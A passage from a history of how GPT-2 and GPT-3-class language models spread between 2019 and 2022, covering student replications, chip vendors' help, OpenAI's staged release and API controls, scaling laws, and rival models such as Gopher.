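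Google's T5 followed in October. Its largest version had 11 billion parameters, seven times as many as GPT-2, and Google released the weights. T5 competed with GPT-2 less directly than its size suggests, because Google kept both halves of the original transformer and trained it mainly to fill in missing stretches of text. It was designed for tasks such as translation, summarising and answering questions, rather than open-ended writing.

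| Model | Date in 2019 | Largest size | Computing | Largest weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | Late May | 1.5 billion | 256 TPU cores, two weeks | By email; public in September |
| Leahy's copy | June | 1.5 billion | About $43,000, donated | Not released |
| OpenGPT-2 | 22 August | 1.5 billion | About $500,000 for ten models, donated | Public |
| CTRL | September | 1.63 billion | 256 TPU cores, about two weeks | Public |
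| T5 | October | 11 billion | Google's own TPUs | Public |

### Why chip sellers helped

All of these models ran on Google's TPUs. Google's cloud division competes with Nvidia, which makes most of the GPUs used for AI. Programmers have to adapt a large model's code to one kind of chip, so anyone who starts from published TPU code will probably keep renting TPUs. Gokaslan told Shevlane that for a while GPT-2 was much easier to train on Google's chips than on any others, which made it good advertising for them.

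Google gave away time on its chips through the TensorFlow Research Cloud. Leahy had applied without saying what he was working on, and the chips he first received had too little memory for the full model. He had nearly given up when the Google team asked for feedback, so he told them about GPT-2 and said he would need a whole TPU pod, a large cluster of these chips. They lent him one. By the time the Brown students asked for help, Leahy's announcement had attracted more attention than Google wanted, and the team asked the students to release their model quietly.

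Nvidia followed in August with Megatron-LM, a method for splitting one large model across many GPUs. It demonstrated the method on a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code but not the weights. This suited a chip company, because the code gave other people a reason to buy GPUs, while releasing the weights would have saved them the trouble of training and might have brought bad publicity. Gokaslan thought that a high-school student with enough money could train a GPT-2 with Nvidia's code.

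Competition between sellers of chips therefore spread GPT-2 faster than any other commercial rivalry. Google's cloud team and Nvidia could both profit from the copying without having a better language model than OpenAI's. Their help also removed the main obstacle for the two student teams, who had time and some skill but could not have paid for the computing.

### Who followed OpenAI's example

Several organisations that could have released a large model chose not to. Hugging Face, which was then developing a chatbot, wrote in May that it would not publish a model bigger than those OpenAI had published. An employee told Shevlane that the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2 that releasing a larger model seemed unfair. AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator. It thought the danger of fake news was exaggerated, but deferred to colleagues who had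 considered the matter carefully. In June, a team from Facebook and Harvard withheld a model with 1.4 billion parameters.

Microsoft is usually listed among the developers that withheld models because it did not share the weights of Turing-NLG, a 17-billion-parameter model. It announced Turing-NLG in February 2020, three months after OpenAI had released the largest GPT-2. Google had done much the same as Microsoft a month earlier with a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot.

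The evidence about motives is thin. The claims that Nvidia feared bad publicity and that Microsoft worried about machine-written text come from Cameron, of OpenAI, and Shevlane could not interview the developers. A company that has paid to train the largest language model also has ordinary commercial reasons to keep it private. The evidence for Hugging Face and AI21 is better because they gave their reasons publicly at the time.

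Companies found it easier than universities to withhold models. They review papers before publication, employ lawyers and press officers, and can stop their researchers from publishing, which universities rarely can do. However, Salesforce and Google, as well as universities, released full-size models without following OpenAI's release schedule.

### How long the lead lasted

Shevlane estimates that a malicious actor could first have downloaded a model similar to the largest GPT-2 about 4 to 7 months after GPT-2 was announced. He does not say which events mark the two ends of that range, but the dates suggest them. The lower figure roughly fits the appearance of Grover about three and a half months after GPT-2, when someone with a plausible name and a university email address might have persuaded Zellers to send the weights. The upper figure fits September, seven months after the announcement,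 when Salesforce released CTRL and Zellers's team made the largest Grover public.

OpenGPT-2 was released on 22 August 2019, 189 days after OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February. That interval, a little over six months, is the best single figure for how long it took a downloadable copy to appear. The copy was slightly weaker than the original, so a strict reader could choose a later date. OpenAI released the original after 264 days, which sets the upper limit at just under nine months.

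A rival model appeared sooner. Grover matched GPT-2's size in three and a half months and was better at writing news, though it was trained only on news. In August OpenAI wrote that it had spoken since February with "more than five groups" who had replicated GPT-2. It did not name them, date their work or say how good their models were, and Leahy's case shows how easily a developer can overestimate a copy. Even so, the statement suggests that rivals had caught up within six months, mostly without publicizing it.

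All these figures count from the announcement. Versions of GPT-2 had already impressed OpenAI's staff in late 2018, so OpenAI's lead in development was some weeks or months longer.

### The arguments over the delay

Many researchers thought withholding the model was futile. An assistant professor at New York University told reporters that one person with enough computing power could reproduce it in a month or two. It took longer than that, but the professor was right that one person could do it. The methods were public, OpenAI had described its data, and Google was offering free use of the necessary chips.

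Clark later came to think that the delay backfired. In his newsletter, *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) suspects that fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply released it, because they would have been less eager to prove OpenAI wrong. The evidence from 2019 supports him on motives. Leahy was drawn by the mystique, and the teams in Washington and at Brown built their own models after failing to get the access they wanted. But an open release in February would have made the full model available to everyone that day. OpenAI gained about six months by withholding it, even if doing so provoked several copies along the way. The drawback was that more people learned to train such models, and they kept their skills, code and data for the next one.

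The delay could not have lasted much longer anyway. Clark took an estimate of $50,000 for the original training and doubled it to $100,000 to be cautious. He also doubled the estimate for the same work in 2024, which brought it to $500. By that reckoning, the cost fell by a factor of 200 in five years.

Other critics called the decision a publicity stunt. OpenAI had briefed journalists before it gave researchers anything to test, and in 2019 it also moved away from being a pure non-profit and raised investment. It could hardly warn people that its model was dangerously good without also advertising itself. Shevlane's interviews show that the worry about misuse began months before there was anything to publicise, but also that OpenAI wanted attention, at least for the idea of cautious publication. The two motives are compatible, and the record does not show how much each mattered.

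*Hindering the defence.* Zellers complained more specifically that researchers could not learn to detect the output of the best generators if they could not study them. His team trained several detectors on 5,000 articles written by Grover and plenty of real news, then tested them on new articles. The best detectors built from existing models were right 73% of the time, while one built from Grover was right 92% of the time. Zellers and colleagues concluded that publishing strong generators helps people defend against them.

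The experiment favoured Grover because the detector started from an earlier snapshot of the training run that had produced the generator, so the two models were very similar. OpenAI found that fine-tuning a model, as a propagandist could do, lowered detection rates. The existing models in the comparison were also fairly small, with at most 355 million parameters.

A detector can score well in such a test and still be useless in practice. For the final release, OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest GPT-2's output, but judged it not accurate enough to use alone. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 articles on a website are machine-written, and that the detector also wrongly flags 5% of the human-written ones. It would correctly flag 95 articles and wrongly flag 495, so about five out of six flagged articles would be the work of humans. OpenAI thought that a working system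 would need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. With 99.9% accuracy on both kinds of article, the detector would catch nearly all the machine-written ones and wrongly flag about ten others.

Zellers was nonetheless right that OpenAI had shared too little with researchers. Four partner universities could not study the model as thoroughly as the whole field could, and OpenAI's refusals led directly to two of the copies. Grover's release shows that a developer could share the weights with many more researchers without posting them publicly, although a Google search of the applicant's name is a weak safeguard.

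Staged release was supposed to produce evidence of any misuse, and Solaiman and colleagues reported what OpenAI found. OpenAI's staff monitored forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They saw some talk of using GPT-2, mostly soon after the press coverage, and a few explicit plans. The people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning, and nobody appeared to be writing working tools. OpenAI could not observe skilled criminals or governments in the same way, though it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

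OpenAI's partners showed that GPT-2 could be misused. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of the model's articles out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI cited the small gain between the last two as a reason to release the largest model. By the same measure, the 774-million version it had released in August was already nearly as credible, so withholding the largest for another eleven weeks protected very little.

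GPT-2 was probably safe enough to release in February 2019. Finding no misuse during the delay does not prove that the delay was unnecessary, since it might have prevented some, but what happened after November is better evidence. Clark wrote that every abuse on OpenAI's list eventually occurred, but mostly with much better systems released far later, once chat windows had made them simple to use. He thought the harm had so far been less serious than OpenAI expected. The most disruptive use he saw, people filling the internet with cheap text to earn money, was not on the list. He was writing partly to argue against heavy regulation, but he was also criticising his own earlier judgement.

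Shlegeris argued that if developers are to withhold a harmful model one day, they need to have practised, and others need to have got used to letting them do so. This argument does not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision on similar grounds, as the start of a habit of considering misuse before publishing. But a false alarm could make people less willing to believe the next warning. Clark now thinks that OpenAI should have run more experiments to support its warnings, as it did for fake news but not for impersonation.

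The habit partly took hold. In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI held a dinner at which people from several laboratories discussed whether to check papers for possible misuse before publication. They did not agree, but one guest planned to look into adding such a check to their company's review. OpenAI used staged release again in 2021 for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. It had worried mainly about surveillance, but after the first release it found people using CLIP to steer programs that generate images, which had not been high on its list of likely uses.

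## GPT-3 and access through an interface, 2020

After OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 in November 2019, other companies announced bigger models but did not release most of them. Google described Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, in January 2020. Microsoft followed in February with Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion. In May OpenAI described GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI never released the weights, but from June it let selected users send text to the model through an API. This kept GPT-3 under OpenAI's control far longer than staged release had kept GPT-2.

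### Meena and Turing-NLG

Most chatbots of the time combined hand-written rules with several separate programs. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) tested whether one large network could do better. They trained the network, called Meena, on 40 billion words of public social media conversations, which took 30 days on 2,048 TPU cores. Crowd workers then judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. For example, "That's nice" is a sensible reply to someone who loves tennis, but it isn't specific because it would fit almost any remark. Averaged over the two questions, Meena scored 79% and humans 86%. Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won a well-known competition five times, scored 56%.

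Google's researchers also compared many versions of Meena and found that the better a version predicted text, the higher people rated its conversation. The relation was nearly linear. A company that wanted a better chatbot could therefore concentrate on prediction, which larger models were known to improve.

Google published sample conversations but not the model. Facebook's researchers pointed out in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) that Google had also withheld its test conversations and the exact wording of the question it asked the raters.

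Google used a lot of computation to train Meena for a model of its size. Training went through the same text 164 times, or about 10 trillion tokens in all, and Epoch AI puts the training compute at 1.1E+23 FLOP. That is just over Cottier's threshold for a GPT-3-like model, though Google trained Meena only on conversations. GPT-3 was 67 times larger, and OpenAI used about three times as much compute to train it, going through most of the text no more than once.

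### A formula for larger models

OpenAI had a reason for preferring size. In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had put the fall in loss with size into a formula, based on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters:

L = (8.8E+13 / N)^0.076

Here L is the loss and N is the number of parameters, excluding the token vectors. The formula applies when there is plenty of text and training continues until the model has almost stopped improving. Because the exponent is small, doubling N lowers the loss by only about 5%. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 (a perplexity of 10) for a model of GPT-2's size, and 1.60 (a perplexity of 5) for one with 175 billion parameters.

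The loss fell in a similar way with more text (an exponent of 0.095) and with more computation (0.050). Kaplan's group also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and text. The best number of parameters grew as computation to the power of 0.73, and the best amount of text as computation to the power of 0.27. A developer with ten times the computation should therefore make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

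This looks odd because the exponents show that the loss falls faster with extra text than with extra parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model learns more from each token, so it needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. It also attributes the building of models as large as GPT-3 to this advice. DeepMind found in 2022 that following the advice meant training large models on too little text, but in 2020 it was the best available guide to spending a large budget.

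Relying on the formula was risky because GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of any model used to fit it. The curve could have flattened at any point before that size, and OpenAI would have spent millions of dollars to find out. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that the curve barely flattened.

### What GPT-3 could do

Brown's group kept GPT-2's design almost unchanged. They trained eight models, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and used the name GPT-3 mainly for the largest. About 60% of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI cut this text from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes by removing duplicates and favouring pages that resembled better-written sources. Another 22% came from an enlarged version of GPT-2's collection of pages linked on Reddit, and the rest was books and Wikipedia.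 OpenAI sampled the better sources more often, so training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times on average but less than half of the Common Crawl text.

GPT-1 and BERT needed fine-tuning on thousands of examples for each new task. With GPT-3, a user could instead put a few examples in the text sent to the model, a method called few-shot prompting. For instance, the text might begin with an instruction to translate English into French, give "sea otter" with its translation "loutre de mer", and end with "cheese" and an arrow. The model's weights don't change. It only predicts the next token, and the example makes the French word "fromage" the most likely continuation. GPT-2 could do a little of this, but its results were poor.

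Few-shot prompting worked much better with the largest model than with the smaller ones. Brown and colleagues tested each model size on several kinds of arithmetic, with 2,000 problems of each kind. GPT-3 got all of the two-digit additions right, 80% of the three-digit ones and about 10% of the five-digit ones. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half of the two-digit additions right. To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, the researchers searched its training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17.

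Turing-NLG had scored 68% on LAMBADA, a test of guessing a passage's last word. Critics had pointed out that it was twice as large as Nvidia's Megatron-LM but only 1.5 points better, and argued that further increases in scale were not the way forward. GPT-3 scored 76% without examples and 86% with them. The examples helped by showing the model that the answer had to be a single word.

OpenAI also repeated its fake news experiment. It had each model write articles of around 200 words from the headlines of 25 news stories, then asked about 80 Americans per model to tell these articles from the real ones. The readers were right 86% of the time about a deliberately bad model and 52% of the time about GPT-3, when guessing would have given 50%. The result was the same for longer articles. However, the readers could not look anything up, and GPT-3's articles often contained factual errors that a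 search would have exposed.

GPT-3 did little better than chance at deciding whether one sentence followed from another, or whether two sentences used a word in the same sense. It also had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. Some of its scores may also be slightly too high. OpenAI had tried to remove test questions from the training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. The researchers estimated that the leftover questions made little difference on most tests.

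Many researchers were surprised that GPT-3's abilities came from little more than a larger model and more text. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) records this reaction in its account of a discussion among researchers from several fields. Several of them expected still larger models to keep improving.

### What OpenAI published and what it kept

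The paper gave the number of layers, the learning rate and the batch size for all eight models, along with the proportions of the training text, the filtering method and the amount of computation. It also discussed bias and misuse at length. OpenAI's staff had continued to monitor forums where people discuss online fraud and disinformation, and had found less experimentation with language models than in early 2019 and no successful use of them.

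OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights, training code or training text. It described two of the text sources only as collections of books from the internet, named Books1 and Books2. It also did not publish the software that divided the model among many GPUs. GPT-3 was far too large to fit on one, so anyone who wanted to copy it had to write such software or wait for somebody else to publish it.

OpenAI tried to draw little attention to the GPT-3 paper. The senior employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron told him that the company had aimed for "a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and analysis. OpenAI did not announce it on its blog or lead with a striking sample, as it had with GPT-2's unicorn story. Cameron said this was partly because of concern that an exciting paper might encourage others to race towards AGI, meaning AI with the general abilities of a human.

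### Microsoft's part

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster of Nvidia GPUs that Microsoft provided. In July 2019 the two companies, OpenAI and Microsoft, had announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and become its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI said in its statement that it needed a great deal of money for computing. It said that selling a product, the obvious way to raise the money, would change its focus, so it planned to license some of its technology instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for bringing it to market.

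Within a year OpenAI had a product anyway. The API began in early 2020 as an internal tool that let more staff try the company's larger models. According to Cameron, they soon realised it might be good enough to sell, and the Microsoft agreement gave them "a slight incentive" to earn money.

On 22 September 2020 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, announced that Microsoft had taken an exclusive licence to GPT-3 for its own products and services. Microsoft was an investor in OpenAI, and its money had paid for a model that few others could afford to build. OpenAI said the same day that the deal would not affect customers of the API. Microsoft's rivals could therefore still pay to send text to GPT-3, but they could not license the model itself. The companies did not publish the terms, so outsiders could not tell exactly what Microsoft received.

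### How the API worked

Users could type requests into a web page or send them from a program. They chose the size of the model, the length of the answer and how often the model picked less likely words. Shevlane estimated that in early 2022 a dollar paid for about 10,000 words with the largest model, counting both the user's request and the model's answer.

Shevlane described the controls as they stood in February 2022. At first people had to join a waiting list, but by then anyone in an approved country could open an account. Developers who wanted to build GPT-3 into a product still needed OpenAI's approval before launch. The rules excluded products that posted on social media, dealt with politics or adult content, or were used in sensitive decisions such as credit checks. They also excluded products that gave customers full access to the model, since those customers could have used it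 to get around the other rules. OpenAI's staff sometimes asked a developer for a login and tried to make the product misbehave.

By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day, far too many for people to read, so OpenAI built programs to flag suspicious text. One looked for political content that could be election propaganda. If a customer broke the rules, OpenAI could close the account, and the customer, who had no copy of the model, would lose access to it. OpenAI often asked for changes first. In April 2021 it found through its monitoring that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI had the game's makers add a filter, and players soon complained that it blocked innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop".

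Monitoring was much less useful when the text looked harmless. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, an undergraduate at Berkeley, had no access to GPT-3, but he persuaded a PhD student to run his requests. For about two weeks he published roughly one GPT-3 self-help article a day without saying that a machine had written them. One reached the top of Hacker News, a popular forum for programmers. OpenAI did not stop him. Porr told Shevlane that nothing in the articles would have shown OpenAI that he was using them to deceive readers.

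Even so, the API gave OpenAI far more control than it had over GPT-2. In 2019 it could only decide which sizes to publish, and it could not take back a model that people had downloaded. With the API it could give customers the largest model immediately, forbid particular uses and tighten the rules when something went wrong. It could also see much of what people did with the model, whereas with GPT-2 it had to search the internet for signs of use.

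Researchers could do less through the API than with a downloaded model. The API returned text and, by default, the probabilities of only the five most likely next tokens. Researchers could not inspect the network's internal calculations, so they could not study how it arrived at an answer. They also could not search the training text, change how OpenAI had trained the model or keep a copy in case OpenAI replaced it. OpenAI later added access to some of the model's internal output, and from December 2021 customers could fine-tune the model on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI also offered academics a discount.

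Cameron argued that few academics could have run a model of that size anyway, and that the API at least let them study it. Connor Leahy had decided against releasing his copy of GPT-2 and was now trying to build an open GPT-3 at EleutherAI. He agreed in part, estimating that the hardware needed to run GPT-3 would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. But he expected later models to be dangerous, and wanted researchers to have the weights so that people could learn how this one worked before then. The API was little help with that because it returned only text and a few probabilities.

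### Why the cost of training mattered

OpenAI could control GPT-3 only while users had no equally good model to download. Shevlane argues that the high cost of training made this control possible, and calls that barrier a "compute moat". People who couldn't afford to build such a model had to use one from a company that could, and the company could set conditions.

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
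| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Training compute | 2.5E+21 FLOP | 3.1E+23 FLOP |
| Cost of one training run | $25,000 to $50,000 | About $12 million (90% interval $5 million to $33 million) |
| Fits on a single GPU | Generally | No |

The two costs are not quite comparable, because Shevlane's range for GPT-2 is what a copier would have paid to rent the chips, while Cottier's figure for GPT-3 is an estimate of what OpenAI's own training run cost. The GPT-3 figure is 240 to 480 times higher, although the computation grew only about 125 times. But even if GPT-3's run cost just $5 million, a student or a university department could not have afforded it.

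In 2019 Google lent Leahy enough chips to train a model the size of GPT-2, but when EleutherAI asked for help with GPT-3, Google could not spare enough chips for long enough. Leahy had built his copy of GPT-2 alone, mostly from existing parts. He told Shevlane that he could not have done the same for GPT-3, because splitting a model among many machines required a team of good engineers.

GPT-3's design also reduced the demand for a downloadable copy. Adapting GPT-2 to a particular job usually meant fine-tuning it, which required the weights. With GPT-3, a well-chosen prompt was often enough, and it worked just as well through an API.

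The results support Shevlane's argument. People could download a model like the largest GPT-2 within about seven months, but nobody had released a model of GPT-3's size by the time he was writing in February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3. Meta released OPT-175B that May, but only to approved researchers. Cameron, who worked at OpenAI, had expected the company's lead to last "a year, at best".

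The cost of training kept GPT-3 out of reach of people with little money, but it gave OpenAI only a short lead over its richest competitors. Google, Microsoft and a few other companies could have paid for such a training run in 2020, and DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December of that year.

### Did the paper give the secret away?

Leahy thought that OpenAI prevented little harm by restricting access to GPT-3. He told Shevlane that 99.9% of the damage was done the moment the paper appeared. He compared GPT-3 to the atomic bomb, whose only real secret, according to an old saying, was that it could be built. Most researchers, he said, had thought it silly just to make models larger until OpenAI showed them that it worked.

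He was largely right about companies that could afford to build their own. Cottier counts nine GPT-3-like models produced before OPT-175B, all by developers who didn't have GPT-3's weights. These developers needed computing power, engineers and a reason to spend the money. OpenAI's papers were one reason, but DeepMind had started work on larger language models before the GPT-3 paper came out. Cottier guesses that Google and DeepMind did their work about six months earlier because they knew about GPT-3.

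For everyone else, the weights mattered more than the paper. A small company, a spammer or a university group could not turn the paper into a working model, but could have rented machines to run a downloaded one. Withholding the weights therefore limited who could use GPT-3 without supervision. Leahy worried mainly about the race to build more powerful systems, which the API could not slow.

The API may have made that race worse. OpenAI had written a dull paper to avoid attention, and the paper caused little public excitement in May. But the company then launched the API, a product that needed customers. Google searches for "GPT-3" peaked in the week of 19 to 25 July, nearly two months after the paper, when early users of the API were posting their experiments on Twitter. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets from 12 to 22 July and found that mentions rose from almost none to about 900 every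 three hours. The most popular tweets showed GPT-3 writing working computer programs, which was easier to grasp than a table of test scores.

Public interest is only a rough guide to what competitors were thinking, because the people who ran AI laboratories could read the paper in May. Cottier believes the excitement helped the technology spread, but he is very unsure whether it changed any particular company's plans. The searches show that access to a working model, even without the weights, persuaded many people whom the paper had not reached.

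### How early GPT-3 came

OpenAI also delayed publishing the paper. Cameron told Shevlane that GPT-3 had existed "for a long time" before publication and that the delay was partly a precaution about AGI. He added that the delay lasted only months and was nerve-racking because a competitor could have published first.

Cottier estimates that OpenAI deliberately delayed the GPT-3 paper by about four months. He guesses that training finished in October 2019, seven months before the paper appeared, and allows three months for testing the model and writing. Neither the completion date nor the time spent on testing and writing is public. Meta later took four months to publish a paper on OPT-175B after training it. If OpenAI had needed as long, the deliberate delay would have been about three months.

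Cottier estimates that even after that delay, GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than experts would have expected just before its publication, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. He made three separate estimates and gave each a weight.

| Basis | When to expect GPT-3 | Months after May 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trend in the training compute of notable AI systems | June 2022 | 25 | 30% |
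| The same trend, allowing for a system ten times above it | July 2020 | 2 | 50% |
| A remark by one researcher at an AI safety laboratory | May 2021 | 12 | 20% |

The weighted average is:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months

The first estimate is probably too late, because it uses a trend for average systems and GPT-3 was one of the most expensive of its time. Cottier tried to correct for this in the second. He saw from a chart that language models with ten times the computation of the trend were common, so he used the date when the trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's computation. The third comes from a researcher who thought GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories towards larger models about a year early, which is slightly different from estimating when anyone expected GPT-3.

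This is weak evidence for a figure as exact as 11 months. The estimates run from 2 to 25 months, and their weights are a matter of judgement. The final interval of 5 to 17 months excludes the 2-month estimate, which Cottier trusted most. He acknowledges that the interval should be wider because the first two estimates use the same data. A safer conclusion is that GPT-3 came about two months to two years early.

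The method also measures only computation, and GPT-3 was not a large increase in computation. Google had used a third as much on Meena, which it announced four months before the GPT-3 paper. Far fewer people had foreseen that a model trained only to predict text would learn to do arithmetic and translate when given a few examples in a prompt.

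## How other large companies caught up with GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI's lead over its richest rivals was short. DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper, but did not tell the public for another year, so outsiders had little way of knowing when the lead ended. During that year, companies in China, South Korea, Israel and the United States announced models of about GPT-3's size or larger. Each trained its own model because OpenAI had not shared GPT-3's weights, and none let the public download the full-size version.

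### Cottier's study

The fullest account of this period is Ben Cottier's set of case studies for Rethink Priorities. He examined nine models in detail, including GPT-3. Seven met his definition of a GPT-3-like model, and he included two weaker ones because their histories were informative. He also surveyed every candidate he could find up to September 2022 and counted 13 GPT-3-like models in all. The project took about 500 hours. Cottier consulted about 30 people, of whom about 17 had experience developing large language models and the rest worked on AI governance.

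His dates and sizes come mostly from the developers' own publications, so others can check them. His causal estimates, such as how much GPT-3 sped up its competitors' work, depend on a few conversations and his own judgement. He warns that many of his ranges span a factor of ten and that he often generalises from a few cases.

Cottier might also overrate the effects of publishing, because he thinks that limiting diffusion would be good. In his view, it could delay very powerful AI and leave fewer companies competing to build it. But he concluded that published code and data made little difference to Google and DeepMind, which doesn't support his case for secrecy.

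Cottier later wrote that he would probably no longer class Meta's OPT-175B as a successful replication of GPT-3. His survey would then contain no successful replications, only models that deliberately differed from GPT-3 in some way.

### Eight models in a year

The table gives the largest version of each model and the month in which its builders announced it.

| Announced | Model | Builder | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Access |
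|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | PanGu-alpha | Huawei and partners, China | 207 billion | 5.0E+22, below Cottier's threshold | Full-size weights withheld |
| May 2021 | HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | 204 billion | Uncertain, 5.4E+22 to 6.9E+23 | Weights withheld |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | 178 billion | 3.2E+23 | API |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia, United States | 530 billion | 8.6E+23 | Weights withheld |
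| October 2021 | Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, China | 245 billion | 3.5E+23 | Weights withheld |
| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind, United Kingdom | 280 billion | 5.0E+23 | DeepMind's researchers only |
| December 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, China | 260 billion | Probably close to GPT-3's | Weights withheld |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google, United States | 540 billion | 2.5E+24 | Weights withheld |

Most of the compute figures are calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens. For comparison, GPT-3 took 3.1E+23 FLOP to train. DeepMind's own figure for Gopher, 6.3E+23 FLOP, is higher than the formula gives because it includes calculations that the chips repeated to save memory.

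Staff at Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, published a similar list in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022). Their timeline shows the dense models with 100 billion to 530 billion parameters that developers had disclosed since GPT-3, with a burst of announcements starting about a year after GPT-3. It includes every model in the table except PaLM, which came later, and adds a Google model with 137 billion parameters, the basis of the chatbot LaMDA.

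The two lists disagree about PanGu-alpha because one goes by size and the other by computation. PanGu-alpha had more parameters than GPT-3, but its builders trained it on only about 40 billion tokens, where OpenAI had used 300 billion:

6 × 207 billion × 40 billion ≈ 5.0E+22 FLOP

PanGu-alpha's training used half as much compute as Cottier's threshold and a sixth as much as GPT-3's. Cottier is 90% confident that PanGu-alpha was clearly the weaker model. Its builders reported how well the full-size version predicted text and showed some samples, but they ran none of the usual tests on it. They may have run out of time or money, or hit a technical fault they couldn't fix.

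HyperCLOVA's training compute is harder to estimate. One public database lists 5.4E+22 FLOP without giving a source. Naver mentioned 560 billion tokens in its announcement, which would imply 6.9E+23 FLOP, almost 13 times as much, but it may not have trained the model on all of that text. It trained a smaller version, with 82 billion parameters, on 150 billion tokens. The same amount of text would put the large version at 1.8E+23 FLOP, so HyperCLOVA probably passes the threshold. Cottier thought it as likely as not that the model was at least as capable as GPT-3.

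If HyperCLOVA was as good as GPT-3, OpenAI's public lead lasted 12 months. If it wasn't, the first equal model from a rival was probably Jurassic-1, announced about 15 months after GPT-3.

Each of these companies tried to build something different from GPT-3 rather than an exact copy. A company that spends millions of dollars on a model wants it to do something the existing one can't, such as write good Korean, and its researchers can more easily publish a result that looks new. Most therefore made their model bigger or trained it on another language. AI21 kept to GPT-3's size but split text up differently, using a larger vocabulary of tokens.

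Ganguli and colleagues also tried to explain why so many companies acted at once. Formulas like Kaplan's made the investment less risky because a company could predict that spending more would improve a model's average performance, but it could not predict what the model would be able to do. For example, versions of GPT-3 with under 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the largest got 80%, a jump that the smooth curve of average performance did not show.

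Prestige was another motive. A large model could help a company recruit researchers or sell its other services, and could be a source of national pride. Ganguli's group inferred this partly from the number of announcements. That number is reasonable evidence of why companies publicise models, but weaker evidence of why they build them, because a company that built one for its own use might never have announced it.

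### Gopher's hidden year

DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, according to *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021). The run took 920 hours, or about 38 days, on 4,096 of Google's TPU chips. Gopher had 60% more parameters than GPT-3 but learned from the same number of tokens, 300 billion.

The main engineering problem was memory. Gopher's parameters and the records that the training program keeps about each one filled 2.5 terabytes. Each TPU core had 16 gigabytes, so storing all this took at least 160 cores. DeepMind solved the problem largely with published methods. It used Nvidia's technique from Megatron-LM for splitting a network among chips, and a Microsoft technique for dividing up the training records. The network used GPT-2's design with two changes, one of which came from Transformer-XL, the Google design that had worried OpenAI in January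 2019.

DeepMind compared Gopher with the best published result from any language model on 124 tasks, and Gopher was ahead on 100 of them. Its advantage was largest on tasks that require a lot of knowledge. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and GPT-3 scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. On English reading tests for high-school pupils, Gopher scored 71.6% and GPT-3 scored 46.8%. Gopher did little better than earlier models at mathematics and logic, and on high-school mathematics it did no better than guessing.

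Gopher's MMLU score may be slightly too high because DeepMind did not remove the test's questions from the training text. But Gopher beat GPT-3 by wide enough margins that nobody seriously disputes that it was the better model. Cottier is 90% confident that it was the first model to surpass GPT-3.

DeepMind caught up with GPT-3 in seven months, but the public didn't learn this until DeepMind's paper appeared in December 2021, about a year and a half after GPT-3. Seven months is an upper limit on how long GPT-3's lead lasted, because another laboratory could have built a better model earlier without announcing it.

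Cottier estimates that DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months sooner, because he allows three of the twelve months before publication for testing the model and writing the paper. Three months looks short for this paper. DeepMind tested Gopher on 152 tasks, trained five smaller models for comparison, and studied toxic language, bias and conversation. The paper also compares Gopher with Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia announced only in October 2021, so DeepMind was still adding material that autumn. It may have kept doing so because nobody was pressing it to publish. Some of the nine months was probably deliberate delay, but how much is unclear.

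DeepMind's motive for delaying the paper is also partly a guess. Geoffrey Irving, the paper's last author, told Cottier that DeepMind withheld Gopher's weights, code and data to limit the spread of things that could cause harm without further work on safety. Cottier supposes that the company delayed the paper for the same reason. Keeping Gopher secret from a competitor would also have been a commercial advantage.

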